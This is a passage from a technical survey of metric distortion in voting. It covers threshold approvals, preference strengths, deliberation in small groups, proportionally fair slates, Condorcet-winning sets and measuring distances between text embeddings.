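To get below 3, the rule needs some information about voters' distances. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023), each voter approves every candidate at most $\alpha$ times as far from her as her favourite. The rule measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest one that a voter approves, adds these distances over the voters, and elects the candidate with the smallest sum. In the two-voter example with $\alpha = 2$, the voter midway approves both candidates and the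 voter at X approves only X. X's sum is 0 and W's is 2, so the rule elects X.

The proof again bounds the distance from $v$ to $w$ using a candidate that $v$ approves. Let $x_v$ be the approved candidate nearest to $w$, and let $y_v$ be the one nearest to $o$. Then $d(v,w) \le d(v,x_v) + d(x_v,w)$, and $\sum_v d(x_v,w) \le \sum_v d(y_v,o)$ because $w$ has the smallest such sum.

- If $v$ approves $o$, then $d(y_v,o) = 0$ and $d(v,x_v) \le \alpha\,d(v,o)$.
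- If she does not, $o$ is more than $\alpha$ times as far from her as her favourite. So $d(v,x_v) < d(v,o)$, and $d(y_v,o) \le d(t_v,o) < (1 + 1/\alpha)\,d(v,o)$.

The distortion is therefore at most the larger of $\alpha$ and $2 + 1/\alpha$. These are equal at $\alpha = 1+\sqrt2$, which gives a distortion of about 2.414, the best possible from approvals and candidate distances. Adding full rankings might lower the distortion, though not below 2. For rankings and approvals without candidate distances, Anshelevich and colleagues showed only that the best possible distortion is between 2.414 and 3. With approvals alone, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters.

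### How strongly voters prefer

The threshold question works because a ratio of distances limits where a voter can be. Suppose that W and X are $\ell$ apart, and that a voter is $s$ times as far from X as from W. By the triangle inequality, her two distances add up to at least $\ell$ and differ by at most $\ell$, so

$$\frac{\ell}{s+1} \le d(v,W) \le \frac{\ell}{s-1}.$$

If $s = 3$, her distance from W is between $\ell/4$ and $\ell/2$. If $s$ is close to 1, she may be midway between the candidates or very far from both.

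Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, call $s$ the strength of a voter's preference. With two candidates, their rule needs to know only which candidate each voter prefers and whether the strength exceeds $1+\sqrt2$. It counts a strong vote as about 2.414 votes and a weak one as a single vote, which lowers the distortion from 3 for a plain vote to about 1.83. In the two-voter example, X wins by 2.414 to 1. With a threshold of 2, the preferences of the strong voters alone are enough for a distortion of 2, which is still better than a plain vote of everyone.

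The gain is smaller with more candidates. The 2019 rule for that case has distortion 3.35, which beat the best bound known at the time, but rules that ignore strengths now guarantee 3. Exact strengths lower the bound to 2 but can't lower it to 1, because a strength is a ratio of distances and doesn't determine the distances themselves. Suppose W is at 0 and X is at 1 on a line, one voter at 0.293 prefers W, and another voter prefers X, both with strength 2.414. If the second voter is at 0.707, between the candidates, W and X tie. If she is at 1.707, beyond X, W's total distance is 2 and X's is 1.414. The candidates are 1 apart in both cases, so knowing the distance between them would not help.

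Asking for strengths between all pairs of candidates is a lot. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, study a lighter ballot, on which a voter ranks the candidates and marks the strong gaps between neighbours in her ranking. A gap is strong if the upper candidate is at most $\alpha$ times as far from her as the lower one, where $\alpha$ is now below 1. If marking is voluntary, the worst case is still 3, since voters may mark nothing. If every strong gap must have a mark, the distortion is at least

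$$1 + 2\max\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha^{h}}{1+\alpha^{h}}\right), \qquad h = \lfloor m/2 \rfloor.$$

With $\alpha = \frac12$ this is 2 for two candidates and 2.88 for ten, because many small gaps can add up to a large one. For example, two voters rank ten candidates in opposite orders, and neither marks any step as strong. The first voter is at distance 1 from every candidate. The second voter's distances nearly double at each of the first five steps down her ranking, from 0.065 to 2.065, but no step is large enough to count as strong. If the rule elects someone in the lower half of her ranking, the total distance is about 3.065, compared with 1.065 for her favourite, which is a ratio of 2.88.

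The ballot does better when voters place their first strong gap near the top. For such elections the paper gives a rule with distortion below 3, and the bound changes little if a few voters don't fit the pattern. The paper argues that most people do fit, because they separate a few acceptable options from the rest. This is plausible, but the proofs don't depend on evidence from real ballots.

All these results assume that voters know how strong their preferences are and report this honestly. Kempe thinks the first assumption is reasonable for software agents with economic aims, but much less so for people judging politicians. Honesty is also a problem when strong votes count for more. Abramowitz and colleagues answer that strength often shows in actions that take money or time, such as donating or volunteering, but those also depend on how much money and time a person has.

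### Small groups that talk

Discussion can reveal how strongly voters prefer a candidate without anyone having to state a number. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) draw random groups of $k$ voters and give each group two candidates to choose between. Copeland's rule then picks a winner from the groups' decisions. In the averaging model, a group chooses the candidate with the smaller total distance from its members. The pair in the two-voter example chooses X, because the voter at X is much closer to X than to the other candidate, while the voter midway is equally far from both.

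For two candidates W and X at distance $\ell$, take each voter's distance to W minus her distance to X, divided by $\ell$. Social cost depends on the mean of these numbers over all voters. A majority of groups depends on the median of the group averages. Let $\theta$ be the largest mean that is possible when W wins a majority of groups. Then W's total exceeds X's by at most $\theta n\ell$, while the two totals add up to at least $n\ell$, so the ratio is at most

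$$\frac{1+\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

For single voters, $\theta = 0.5$, which gives the familiar ratio of 3. For pairs, $\theta$ is 0.414 and the ratio is 2.414. For groups of three, $\theta$ is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 1.67. As the group size $k$ grows, $\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. With more than two candidates, a Copeland winner may beat the best candidate only indirectly, by beating another candidate who beats the best one. For groups of three, this can square the ratio.

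In the random-choice model, the group's decision is itself a lottery, and each candidate's chance is proportional to the sum of these differences among its supporters. The bounds for any number of candidates are:

| Group size | Averaging | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | | 1.91 |

Groups of three are enough to beat the deterministic bound of 3, and groups of four are enough to beat the lower bound of 2.11 for lotteries without discussion. The restriction to two candidates at a time is essential. If groups could name any candidate, each might have its own candidate that its members like slightly better than a good compromise, but that is about three times as far from everyone else as the compromise is. Whichever of these candidates won, the ratio would be close to 3.

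Deliberation in pairs works better if the organisers choose the pairs well. In *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2025), the organisers take every two candidates in turn and pair as many voters as possible with someone who prefers the other candidate. The rule combines the pairs' decisions with the individual votes. Its distortion is 3 for any number of candidates, which deterministic rules that use only head-to-head counts cannot guarantee. With two candidates its distortion is 2, the best possible for deterministic rules with this information. In a large electorate, a sample of voters is enough, and each person would usually compare one pair of candidates and have at most one conversation.

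Both papers assume that the person with more at stake prevails, and neither tests this on real conversations. A confident speaker with little at stake might win instead. Goel and colleagues favour small groups partly because psychologists have found pressure to conform in groups of about five. They also analyse versions in which strength of preference matters less to the outcome, and the bounds then rise towards the bound for Random Dictatorship.

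### Estimates in place of answers

All of these methods take considerable effort when there are several hundred statements. But participants have usually written something, and a model could use their texts to estimate some of what the ballots leave out.

The distances between candidates seem the easiest to estimate, because the candidates are texts. But knowing them leaves the deterministic bound at 3 unless the rule also has information about the voters beyond their rankings. A participant's own statement could supply it. Preference strengths, which are ratios of distances, need less accuracy than the distances themselves. If a model overestimates all of one voter's distances by the same factor, the ratios are still right, but her weight in the social cost is wrong. A rule that treats the estimates as advice can keep a guarantee from the ballots even if the estimates are poor.

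Which can a model estimate well enough from text: where the candidates are, where a voter is, or how much closer she is to one candidate than to another?

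## Choosing several candidates by distance

Every rule so far has chosen a single winner. Procedures that work with texts usually choose several, because no single statement out of several hundred is likely to suit everyone. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) gives the example of a talk where the audience sends in questions and a moderator picks $k$ of them. Each person hopes the moderator will pick her own question, or at least one close to it. A set of candidates chosen together is a *slate* (called a "committee" in much of the literature). To choose a slate by distance, we first have to define a voter's distance from it.

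### Three costs for one slate

A voter's cost for a slate can be her distance to its nearest member, her distance to its $q$-th nearest member, or the sum of her distances to all members.

Suppose 60 participants in a consultation share one view and 40 share another, and the two views are 10 apart. Each group has written at least five statements that match its view exactly, and the organisers want a slate of five. The table gives the total cost of each possible slate, with the lowest in bold.

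| Seats for the 60 and for the 40 | Nearest | Second nearest | Third nearest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 400 | 400 | **400** | **2,000** |
| 4 and 1 | **0** | 400 | **400** | 2,200 |
| 3 and 2 | **0** | **0** | **400** | 2,400 |
| 2 and 3 | **0** | **0** | 600 | 2,600 |
| 1 and 4 | **0** | 600 | 600 | 2,800 |
| 0 and 5 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 3,000 |

When the score is the sum of each voter's distances to all five members, each seat adds to the total separately, so the best slate is the five best individual candidates, and the larger group gets every seat. When only the distance to each voter's nearest member counts, one seat per group is enough and the other three can go to anyone. If the 40 split into four groups of ten with slightly different views, the best slate under this second rule would give them four seats and the 60 only one.

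How to measure a voter's distance from a slate depends on what the slate is for. Someone who asks a question is satisfied if one of the chosen questions is close to hers, so only the distance to the nearest one matters. Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris point out in *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* that voters electing a parliament that decides by majority want more than half of its members close to them. For a slate of five, the relevant distance is then the one to the third nearest member.

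### What rankings guarantee

Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy showed that if a voter's distance to a slate is the sum of the distances to its members, repeatedly applying a single-winner rule until the slate is full keeps that rule's distortion. Rankings are therefore still enough for a distortion of 3. Caragiannis and colleagues studied the distance to the $q$-th nearest member instead. They found that the best possible distortion, measured against the best slate of the same size, depends on how $q$ compares with the slate size $k$.

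| Member that counts | In a slate of five | Best distortion from rankings |
|---|---|---|
| $q \le k/3$ | nearest | unbounded |
| $k/3 < q \le k/2$ | second nearest | grows in proportion to the number of voters |
| $q > k/2$ | third, fourth or fifth nearest | 3 |

The first two rows also hold for lotteries. Four voters are enough to show the first. The slate has three members, and each voter's cost is the distance to the nearest one. The voters rank the candidates PQRS, QPRS, RSQP and SRQP, and the slate must omit one of the four.

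- If it omits R or S, put the first two voters at 0 together with P and Q, the third voter at 3 with R, and the fourth at 4 with S. The voter whose favourite is missing is 1 away from the slate, but a slate of P, R and S would have cost nothing.
- If it omits P or Q, the mirror image has the same effect.

The rankings do not show which two voters stand at the same point and could share a seat. A rule that uses only rankings may therefore choose candidates at a positive total distance from the voters when the best choice has a total distance of zero, which makes the ratio between the two unbounded.

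The middle row already applies to a slate of two. Suppose 100 voters stand at candidate A, 100 at B and one at C, and they rank the candidates ABC, BAC and CBA. Measure a slate by the total distance from voters to their nearest chosen candidate. C may be a million times farther from B than A is, so a rule that keeps this total within any fixed multiple of the minimum has to include C and drop A or B. But the same rankings also fit A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, where the total is 100 for that slate and 1 for A and B together.

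For $q > k/2$, the proof is short. Any two voters' $q$ nearest members of a slate overlap, because each set contains more than half the slate. By the triangle inequality through a shared member, the distance between the two voters is at most the sum of their costs for the slate. The same inequality holds for two voters and a single candidate, so we can treat each slate as one candidate and run a rule such as Plurality Veto on slates. A voter's ranking of statements determines her ranking of slates. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five statements from 500, so running the rule on every slate is impractical, but Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a fast rule that also has distortion 3.

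When the distances are known, and not just the rankings, choosing a slate by how far each voter is from its nearest member is a standard clustering problem. Banihashem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* that fast algorithms come within a constant factor of the best solution.

Banihashem and colleagues also compare a slate with the best single candidate, which is a much easier target. If everyone is on a line, rankings are enough to find two candidates that always include the best one. In the plane, even a slate of all but one of the $m$ candidates may omit the best one, but the slate's cost is then at most $1 + 2/(m-1)$ times that candidate's, or 1.22 times with ten candidates.

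### Groups that deserve a seat

A slate with the smallest total distance can treat large groups badly. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes a city that is placing three parks. A third of the residents live in each of two small, dense districts that are close together, and the other third live in a sprawling suburb far away. Minimising total distance puts two parks in the suburb and leaves the two dense districts to share one.

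With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, any group of $n/k$ voters (rounded up) is entitled to a seat. A slate is *proportionally fair* if no such group has a candidate outside the slate who is closer to every voter in the group than that voter's nearest candidate on the slate. The rule covers every group of this size, so nobody has to choose in advance which groups matter. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, any 20 voters are entitled to a seat, so giving all five seats to the 60 is unfair.

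Sometimes no slate is fair. Take three voters and three candidates at these distances:

| Voter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If we add a copy of this group very far away and choose three candidates in all, any two voters are entitled to a seat, but one of the groups gets at most one. If that seat goes to X, voters 1 and 2 can both halve their distance by moving to Z. The other choices are symmetric. Chen and colleagues therefore relax the requirement by a factor $\rho$, so that no entitled group may have all its members more than $\rho$ times closer to some unchosen candidate than to any chosen one. The example rules out any general guarantee below 2.

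Their algorithm, *Greedy Capture*, guarantees $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.414. It needs the distances and works as follows.

1. Grow a ball around every candidate, all at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains $n/k$ voters (rounded up) whom no one has captured yet, its candidate gets a seat and captures them.
3. The balls of seated candidates keep growing and capture every further voter they reach.
4. Stop when no voters are left. If there are empty seats, fill them in any way.

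In the bus town with four candidates and three seats, two voters are enough for a seat. At radius 1, A captures the voters at 1 and 2, and C captures those at 7 and 9. The voter at 4 is alone at B, so B doesn't win a seat by capturing voters, and A captures her at radius 3. The third seat is still free and could go to B.

To prove the bound, suppose an entitled group would like to move to candidate $y$, and let $r$ be the distance from $y$ to its farthest member $u$. If no candidate had captured any of the group by radius $r$, $y$ would have won a seat. So some seated candidate $x$ is within $r$ of a member $v$. Let $s = d(v,y)$. Moving to $y$ brings $v$ closer by a factor of at most $r/s$. The path from $u$ to $x$ through $y$ and $v$ is at most $2r + s$ long, so moving brings $u$ closer by a factor of at most $2 + s/r$. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when they are equal, and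 both are then $1+\sqrt2$, so at least one member gains by no more than that factor.

Later work has narrowed the possible range. Micha and Shah showed in 2020 that Greedy Capture does better in Euclidean space. The general lower bound stayed at 2 for seven years, until Cookson and colleagues raised it. They used a computer to search for single-seat elections in which, whichever candidate wins, a majority of voters are much closer to another candidate.

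| Setting | Best factor $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| Any distances | between 2.1508 and 2.414 |
| Any distances, and every voter's own position is a candidate | 2 |
| Euclidean distances | between 1.155 and 2 |
| Distances along a tree, including a line | 1 |
| Rankings only | 4.236 |

Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, observe that the bounds for Greedy Capture also hold if any group of more than $n/(k+1)$ voters deserves a seat. This threshold is the Droop quota, which Scottish council elections use in a slightly modified form. With one seat, every majority deserves that seat.

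### Fair slates from rankings

The last row of the table is surprising after the unbounded results for the nearest member. Those ratios were unbounded because of isolated voters, whom the fairness condition doesn't protect. In the four-voter election with three seats, the voter whose favourite is missing is alone, and a group needs two voters to deserve a seat.

Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2023), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, gave the first constant guarantee from rankings, using the Expanding Approvals Rule of Aziz and Lee. The rule resembles Greedy Capture but uses ballot positions instead of distances. In round $r$, each remaining voter approves her top $r$ candidates. A candidate gets a seat as soon as $n/k$ remaining voters approve it, and those voters leave.

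Kellerhals and Peters lowered the guarantee to $2+\sqrt5$, about 4.236, which matches a known lower bound for rankings. Suppose an entitled group would like to move to candidate $c$. Let $i$ be the member who ranks $c$ lowest, at place $r$. By round $r$ every member has approved $c$, so $c$ would have a seat unless some member $j$ had already left. That member $j$ must have a seated candidate $w$ among her top $r$. There are $r$ candidates within $d(i,c)$ of $i$, and each of them is within $d(j,c) + 2\,d(i,c)$ of $j$. Since $w$ is in $j$'s top $r$, it is also within that distance of $j$. With $x = d(i,c)/d(j,c)$, moving to $c$ brings $j$ closer by a factor of at most $1+2x$. Going from $i$ to $w$ through $c$ and $j$ shows that the factor for $i$ is at most $3 + 2/x$. The first bound rises with $x$ and the second falls, and they are equal when $x$ is the golden ratio, so the smaller of the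 two is never more than $2+\sqrt5$.

Proportional fairness does not guarantee that groups get seats in proportion to their size. Kalayci and colleagues describe an electorate with 100 seats in which 99% of voters are in one cluster and 1% are in another. Giving 99 seats to the small cluster and one to the large cluster satisfies the definition, because every voter has a committee member nearby. Greedy Capture has the same weakness. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, the first seat captures all 60, the second captures the 40, and the rule does not determine who fills the other three. Expanding Approvals removes only 20 voters per seat, so it gives three seats to the 60 and two to the 40.

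Kalayci and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement. If a group is large enough for $t$ seats, its members' total distance to their $t$ nearest members of the slate must be at most $\gamma$ times the total for any other $t$ candidates. In the example, only the split into three and two satisfies this with a finite $\gamma$. In general no constant $\gamma$ is possible, even with all the distances, unless groups have to be larger by some factor $\alpha$ before they count. Expanding Approvals then achieves

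$$\gamma = 1 + 6.71\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, groups have the same rights in a slate of ten as they would in a slate of five, and $\gamma$ is about 14.4. This is a weak guarantee for any one group, but it applies to every group that is large enough.

### Condorcet-winning sets

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine extended the Condorcet winner to slates without using distances. A slate is a *Condorcet-winning set* if no majority of voters prefers the same outsider to every member of the slate. In the three-voter cycle, any two candidates form such a set.

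Small sets are enough even in large elections. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, 2024) restates the original argument, which picks the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, removes it and everyone it beats, and repeats with the rest. Each step removes at least half the remaining candidates, so with $m$ candidates about $\log_2 m$ members suffice. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) showed that six are enough whatever the number of candidates, and *A Few Good Choices* (2025) lowered this to five. Some elections need three, and according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), it is still open whether the general answer is three, four or five.

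*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives a short proof. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a lottery with two properties. At most a share $1-t$ of voters rank any given candidate "high", meaning above more than a share $t$ of the lottery. And one draw satisfies a given voter, in the sense that she ranks everything she likes better "high", with probability at least $1-t$. With $k$ independent draws, all of them fail her with probability at most $t^k$, so some slate of $k$ candidates leaves at most a share $t^k$ of voters unsatisfied. Only these voters, and those who rank the outsider "high", can prefer it to the whole slate. Their share is at most $1 - t + t^k$. The best choice of $t$ gives these limits:

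| Size of slate | Largest share that can prefer an outsider |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 61.5% |
| 4 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 46.5% |

Assuming distances doesn't improve the general bound, because every ranking profile fits some metric, but limiting the space to two dimensions does. Lassota and colleagues proved that four candidates suffice in the plane if distance is the sum of the differences on the two issues, or the larger of them. For the sum, the four are the candidates nearest the origin in each quadrant, where the origin is the median voter position on each issue. Each of them beats every other candidate in its quadrant. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves the same bound for Euclidean distance in the plane.

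The requirement protects only majorities. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, one statement from the larger group is a Condorcet-winning set, which leaves the 40 without a statement of their own. The threshold can be lowered from a half to a fifth, the share of voters that deserves one of five seats, but the formula above then gives a set of 19 members. Proportional fairness keeps the slate at five and instead relaxes the comparison of distances by a factor.

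### When the voters are the candidates

In a consultation, participants often choose among statements they wrote themselves, and each statement marks its author's position. This is called *peer selection*, and it also happens when a department forms a committee from its members.

Peer selection, where the voters are also the candidates, helps rankings only in the easier cases. The ratio is still unbounded in the four-voter election, because every voter stands at her own favourite in both placements. *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2026) shows that, even for people on a line, no constant bound is possible for $q \le k/2$. If cost is the sum of the distances, choosing the $k$ people in the middle has a distortion close to 1 when $k$ is small compared with the number of people, and never above 2. For the worst-off voter, taking half the slate from each end of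 the line gives a distortion of 2 whenever $q > k/3$, compared with 3 when candidates and voters are separate.

In *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved that when distances are known, one can always choose $k$ of the $n$ participants' own positions so that no group of more than $n/(k+1)$ participants is more than twice as close to any alternative as to the chosen positions. The alternative may be any point in the space, so the guarantee also covers statements that nobody submitted, such as ones a language model might write.

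The proof spreads a total weight of 1 over the candidates, with $1/k$ counting as a full seat. It gives each participant the smallest ball around them that holds just over $1/(k+1)$ of the weight. A 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf implies that some spread is stable, meaning that no group could shrink the balls of all its members using only its own share of the weight. The proof then goes through the participants from the smallest ball to the largest and chooses each one whose ball does not overlap the ball of anyone already chosen.

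- The chosen balls are separate and each holds more than $1/(k+1)$ of the weight, so there are at most $k$ of them.
- Anyone left out has a ball that overlaps a chosen one of the same size or smaller, so a chosen position is within twice her radius.
- If a whole entitled group were more than twice as close to some alternative, it could put its weight there and shrink all its members' balls, which the stable spread rules out.

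OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found this proof. It had failed on the general problem but solved the case of one seat. When Cookson and colleagues gave it that solution as an example, it extended the idea to any number of seats.

The proof shows that such a slate exists but gives no fast way to find it, because the stable spread may be hard to compute. Greedy Capture is fast, and its factor is also 2 for Euclidean distances, such as straight-line distances between embeddings.

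## From text to distances

Distance-based rules such as Greedy Capture require estimates of the distances between voters and candidates. Political scientists have estimated positions from votes since the 1980s and from the words of party manifestos since the early 2000s. Text encoders can turn any sentence from any consultation into a vector that serves as its position, but users still have to choose which distance to compute between the vectors.

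### Positions from votes and from words

A roll-call record lists how each legislator voted on each bill. In 1985 Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used such records to give every American lawmaker a position on a line, and *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) notes that the result reproduces the familiar division between Democrats and Republicans. In a later version, which *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) sets out, legislator $i$ votes yes on bill $j$ with probability

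$$\sigma(\alpha_j + x_i\,\eta_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the legislator's ideal point, $\alpha_j$ is the bill's general popularity, and the sign of $\eta_j$ shows which end of the line the bill appeals to. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

This is the spatial model with squared distances. If a bill is at $y$ and the status quo is at $q$, a legislator at $x$ gains $(x-q)^2 - (x-y)^2$ when the bill passes, which equals $(q^2-y^2) + 2(y-q)x$. The first term is the same for every legislator and corresponds to $\alpha$, and $2(y-q)$ corresponds to $\eta$. The gain is zero midway between the bill and the status quo, so legislators on the bill's side of that cut point should vote yes and the others no. For one bill that the 2012 paper examines, the model got 31 of 408 votes wrong.

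A bill that nobody has voted on has no cut point, just as a new statement in a consultation has no votes. *Party Matters* (2018) gives this as the reason researchers turned to the text of bills. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) inferred from a bill's wording how it would divide legislators, and tested the predictions on 12 years of legislative data.

Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, had already estimated positions from text without using votes. Their method, Wordscores, starts from a few reference texts with known positions. Each word gets the average position of these texts, weighted by how common the word is in each. For example, a word that makes up 0.3% of a manifesto at −1 and 0.1% of one at +1 scores −0.5. A new text's score is the average score of its words. The method reproduced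 published estimates of where British and Irish parties stood on economic and social policy. Wordfish, from 2008, needs no reference texts. Researchers now also use large language models to estimate positions. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) has a panel of them score manifestos sentence by sentence and averages the scores.

All these methods place a text on one or a few scales, and for Wordscores and the language-model panel the researcher picks the scale beforehand. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work finding that Euclidean spaces of one to three dimensions fit real preferences poorly, even in politics. An encoder places a text in hundreds of dimensions, but nobody chooses what those dimensions mean.

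### What an encoder computes

An encoder is usually a language model with its last step changed. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token. The encoder then reduces these lists to one. The encoders in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models, average the lists and scale the result to a vector of length 1. The encoder in *Focus On Facts* (2026) keeps only the list for the last token, because an average might dilute the effect of a small factual change. It outputs 320 numbers for any text of up to 1,024 tokens.

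Developers train most encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, moving the vectors in each pair closer to each other and farther from those of other texts. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls this *contrastive* training the dominant method, and *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) traces it from SBERT (2019) and SimCSE (2021) to encoders built on large language models. Which texts belong together depends on the task. According to *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, the main tasks are search, similarity of meaning, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

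In *Focus On Facts*, each training example has an anchor text $A$, a rewording $P$ that keeps its facts, and a version $N$ with a fact changed. The texts of other examples in the same batch serve as further wrong answers. A standard loss for such training is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\kappa\,s(A,P)}}{\sum_{C} e^{\kappa\,s(A,C)}},$$

where $s$ is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\kappa$ is a fixed scale, and the sum runs over the right answer and all the wrong ones. Suppose $\kappa = 20$ and there is one wrong answer. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the fraction is about 0.98, so the loss is small. With similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 it is exactly the same, because only the differences between one anchor's similarities count.

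Training rewards an encoder for correctly ordering other texts by their distance from each text, but hardly at all for keeping the same distance scale from one text to another. Correct orderings are enough to compute each voter's ranking of the candidates, but social cost adds up distances across voters, which requires a common scale.

If a participant has written one text, her ideal point is the vector of that text, so her distance to her own statement is zero. Many participants write several. *Embeddings for Preferences* uses 11 datasets from online deliberations, in which 1,462 participants wrote 6,458 texts, more than four each on average. We can treat each text as a separate position, or average a participant's vectors and scale the result back to length 1. If the vectors of two of her texts are at right angles, their average is halfway between them, which may not match anything she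 wrote.

### Three ways to measure the gap between two vectors

For vectors $v$ and $c$ of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the cosine similarity is the inner product $v\cdot c$, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Software often reports $1-\cos\theta$ as "cosine distance". Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows how this is related to the straight-line distance:

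$$1-\cos\theta = \tfrac12\,\|v-c\|^2.$$

Cosine distance between unit vectors is half the squared Euclidean distance, and it is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. If the vectors of three texts point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the third is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only about 0.59.

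| Measure | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Detour in total | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Angle in degrees | 45 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

In the first row, the detour is shorter than the direct route. This happens because $1-\cos\theta$ grows slowly at small angles and then faster, so many small steps can add up to less than one large one. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) proves that any increasing function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards there breaks the triangle inequality. Straight-line distance and the angle are both metrics.

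All three measures grow with the angle, so they rank all pairs of texts identically, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out for the first two. If a computer fills in the ballots from embeddings, Plurality Veto elects the same statement with any of the three. Greedy Capture also picks the same slate, because it uses only the order in which the growing balls reach the voters. But Greedy Capture's factor of 2 for straight-line distances becomes a factor of 4 in cosine distance.

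The choice does matter for a rule that adds up distances. Suppose three participants are at 0 degrees and two at 90, and the candidates are a statement at 0 and a compromise at 30.

| Total over five participants | Statement at 0° | Statement at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | **2.83** | 3.55 |
| Angle in degrees | **180** | 210 |
| One minus cosine | 2 | **1.40** |

Cosine distance rises by 0.13 between 0 and 30 degrees, but by 0.5 between 60 and 90 degrees. Compared with the majority's position, the compromise is therefore only slightly farther from the three participants and much closer to the other two. Cosine distance favors the compromise, while straight-line distance and angle favor the majority's position.

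In general, squared distances favour the mean and plain distances favour the median. If $\bar v$ is the average of the $n$ voters' vectors, then

$$\sum_v \|v-c\|^2 = \sum_v\|v-\bar v\|^2 + n\,\|c-\bar v\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the candidate nearest the mean has the smallest total squared distance. On a line, the total of plain distances is smallest at the median voter. If the voter at 9 in the bus town moves to 30, B still has the smallest total distance, 35 against 39 for A and 40 for C. But the mean moves from 4.6 to 8.8, and C now wins by squared distance. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, which limits how far one participant can pull the result.

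How much can a rule lose by adding up cosine distances if people's real costs are the straight-line distances? Let $w$ be the candidate nearest the mean and $o$ the best candidate. For each voter,

$$d(v,w) \le d(v,o) + d(o,\bar v) + d(\bar v,w) \le d(v,o) + 2\,d(o,\bar v),$$

and the distance from $o$ to the average voter is at most the average distance from $o$ to the voters. Summing gives a ratio of at most 3. The ratio can come close to that. With 99 voters at 0 and one at 100 on a line, a candidate at 1.9 has a smaller total of squares than a candidate at 0 (9,981 against 10,000), but its total distance is 286 instead of 100. The sphere of unit vectors is almost flat in any small patch, so a scaled-down version of this election fits there too.

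A rule that uses everyone's exact position but adds up the wrong function of distance has the same worst case as a good rule that uses only ballots. The right function depends on how fast a person's dissatisfaction grows as statements move away from her own view, which the encoder cannot measure. *Embeddings for Preferences* assumes squared distance, as the roll-call model does, while most of the literature on distortion assumes plain distance.

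### The bound of 3 with squared distances

Rankings give a weaker guarantee if candidates should be judged by their total squared distance to voters instead of their total distance. In the two-voter example, voter 1 is midway between W and X, which are 2 apart, and voter 2 is at X. Squaring the distances makes W's total $1+4=5$ and leaves X's at 1, so the ratio of W's total to X's rises from 3 to 5.

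Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, found that this is not yet the worst placement. If voter 2 is a distance $\delta$ beyond X, the ratio is

$$\frac{1 + (2+\delta)^2}{1+\delta^2}.$$

With plain distances, moving her outwards would only lower the ratio. With squared distances, a small step $\delta$ adds almost nothing to X's cost but about $4\delta$ to W's. The ratio is largest at $\delta = \sqrt2-1 \approx 0.41$, where it equals $3+2\sqrt2 \approx 5.83$.

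With two candidates, majority rule does no worse than this. Each supporter of W is at least 1 from X and no farther from W than from X, and a supporter of X at distance $\delta$ from X is at most $2+\delta$ from W. The placement above reaches all these limits, and X has as many supporters as it can while W still wins.

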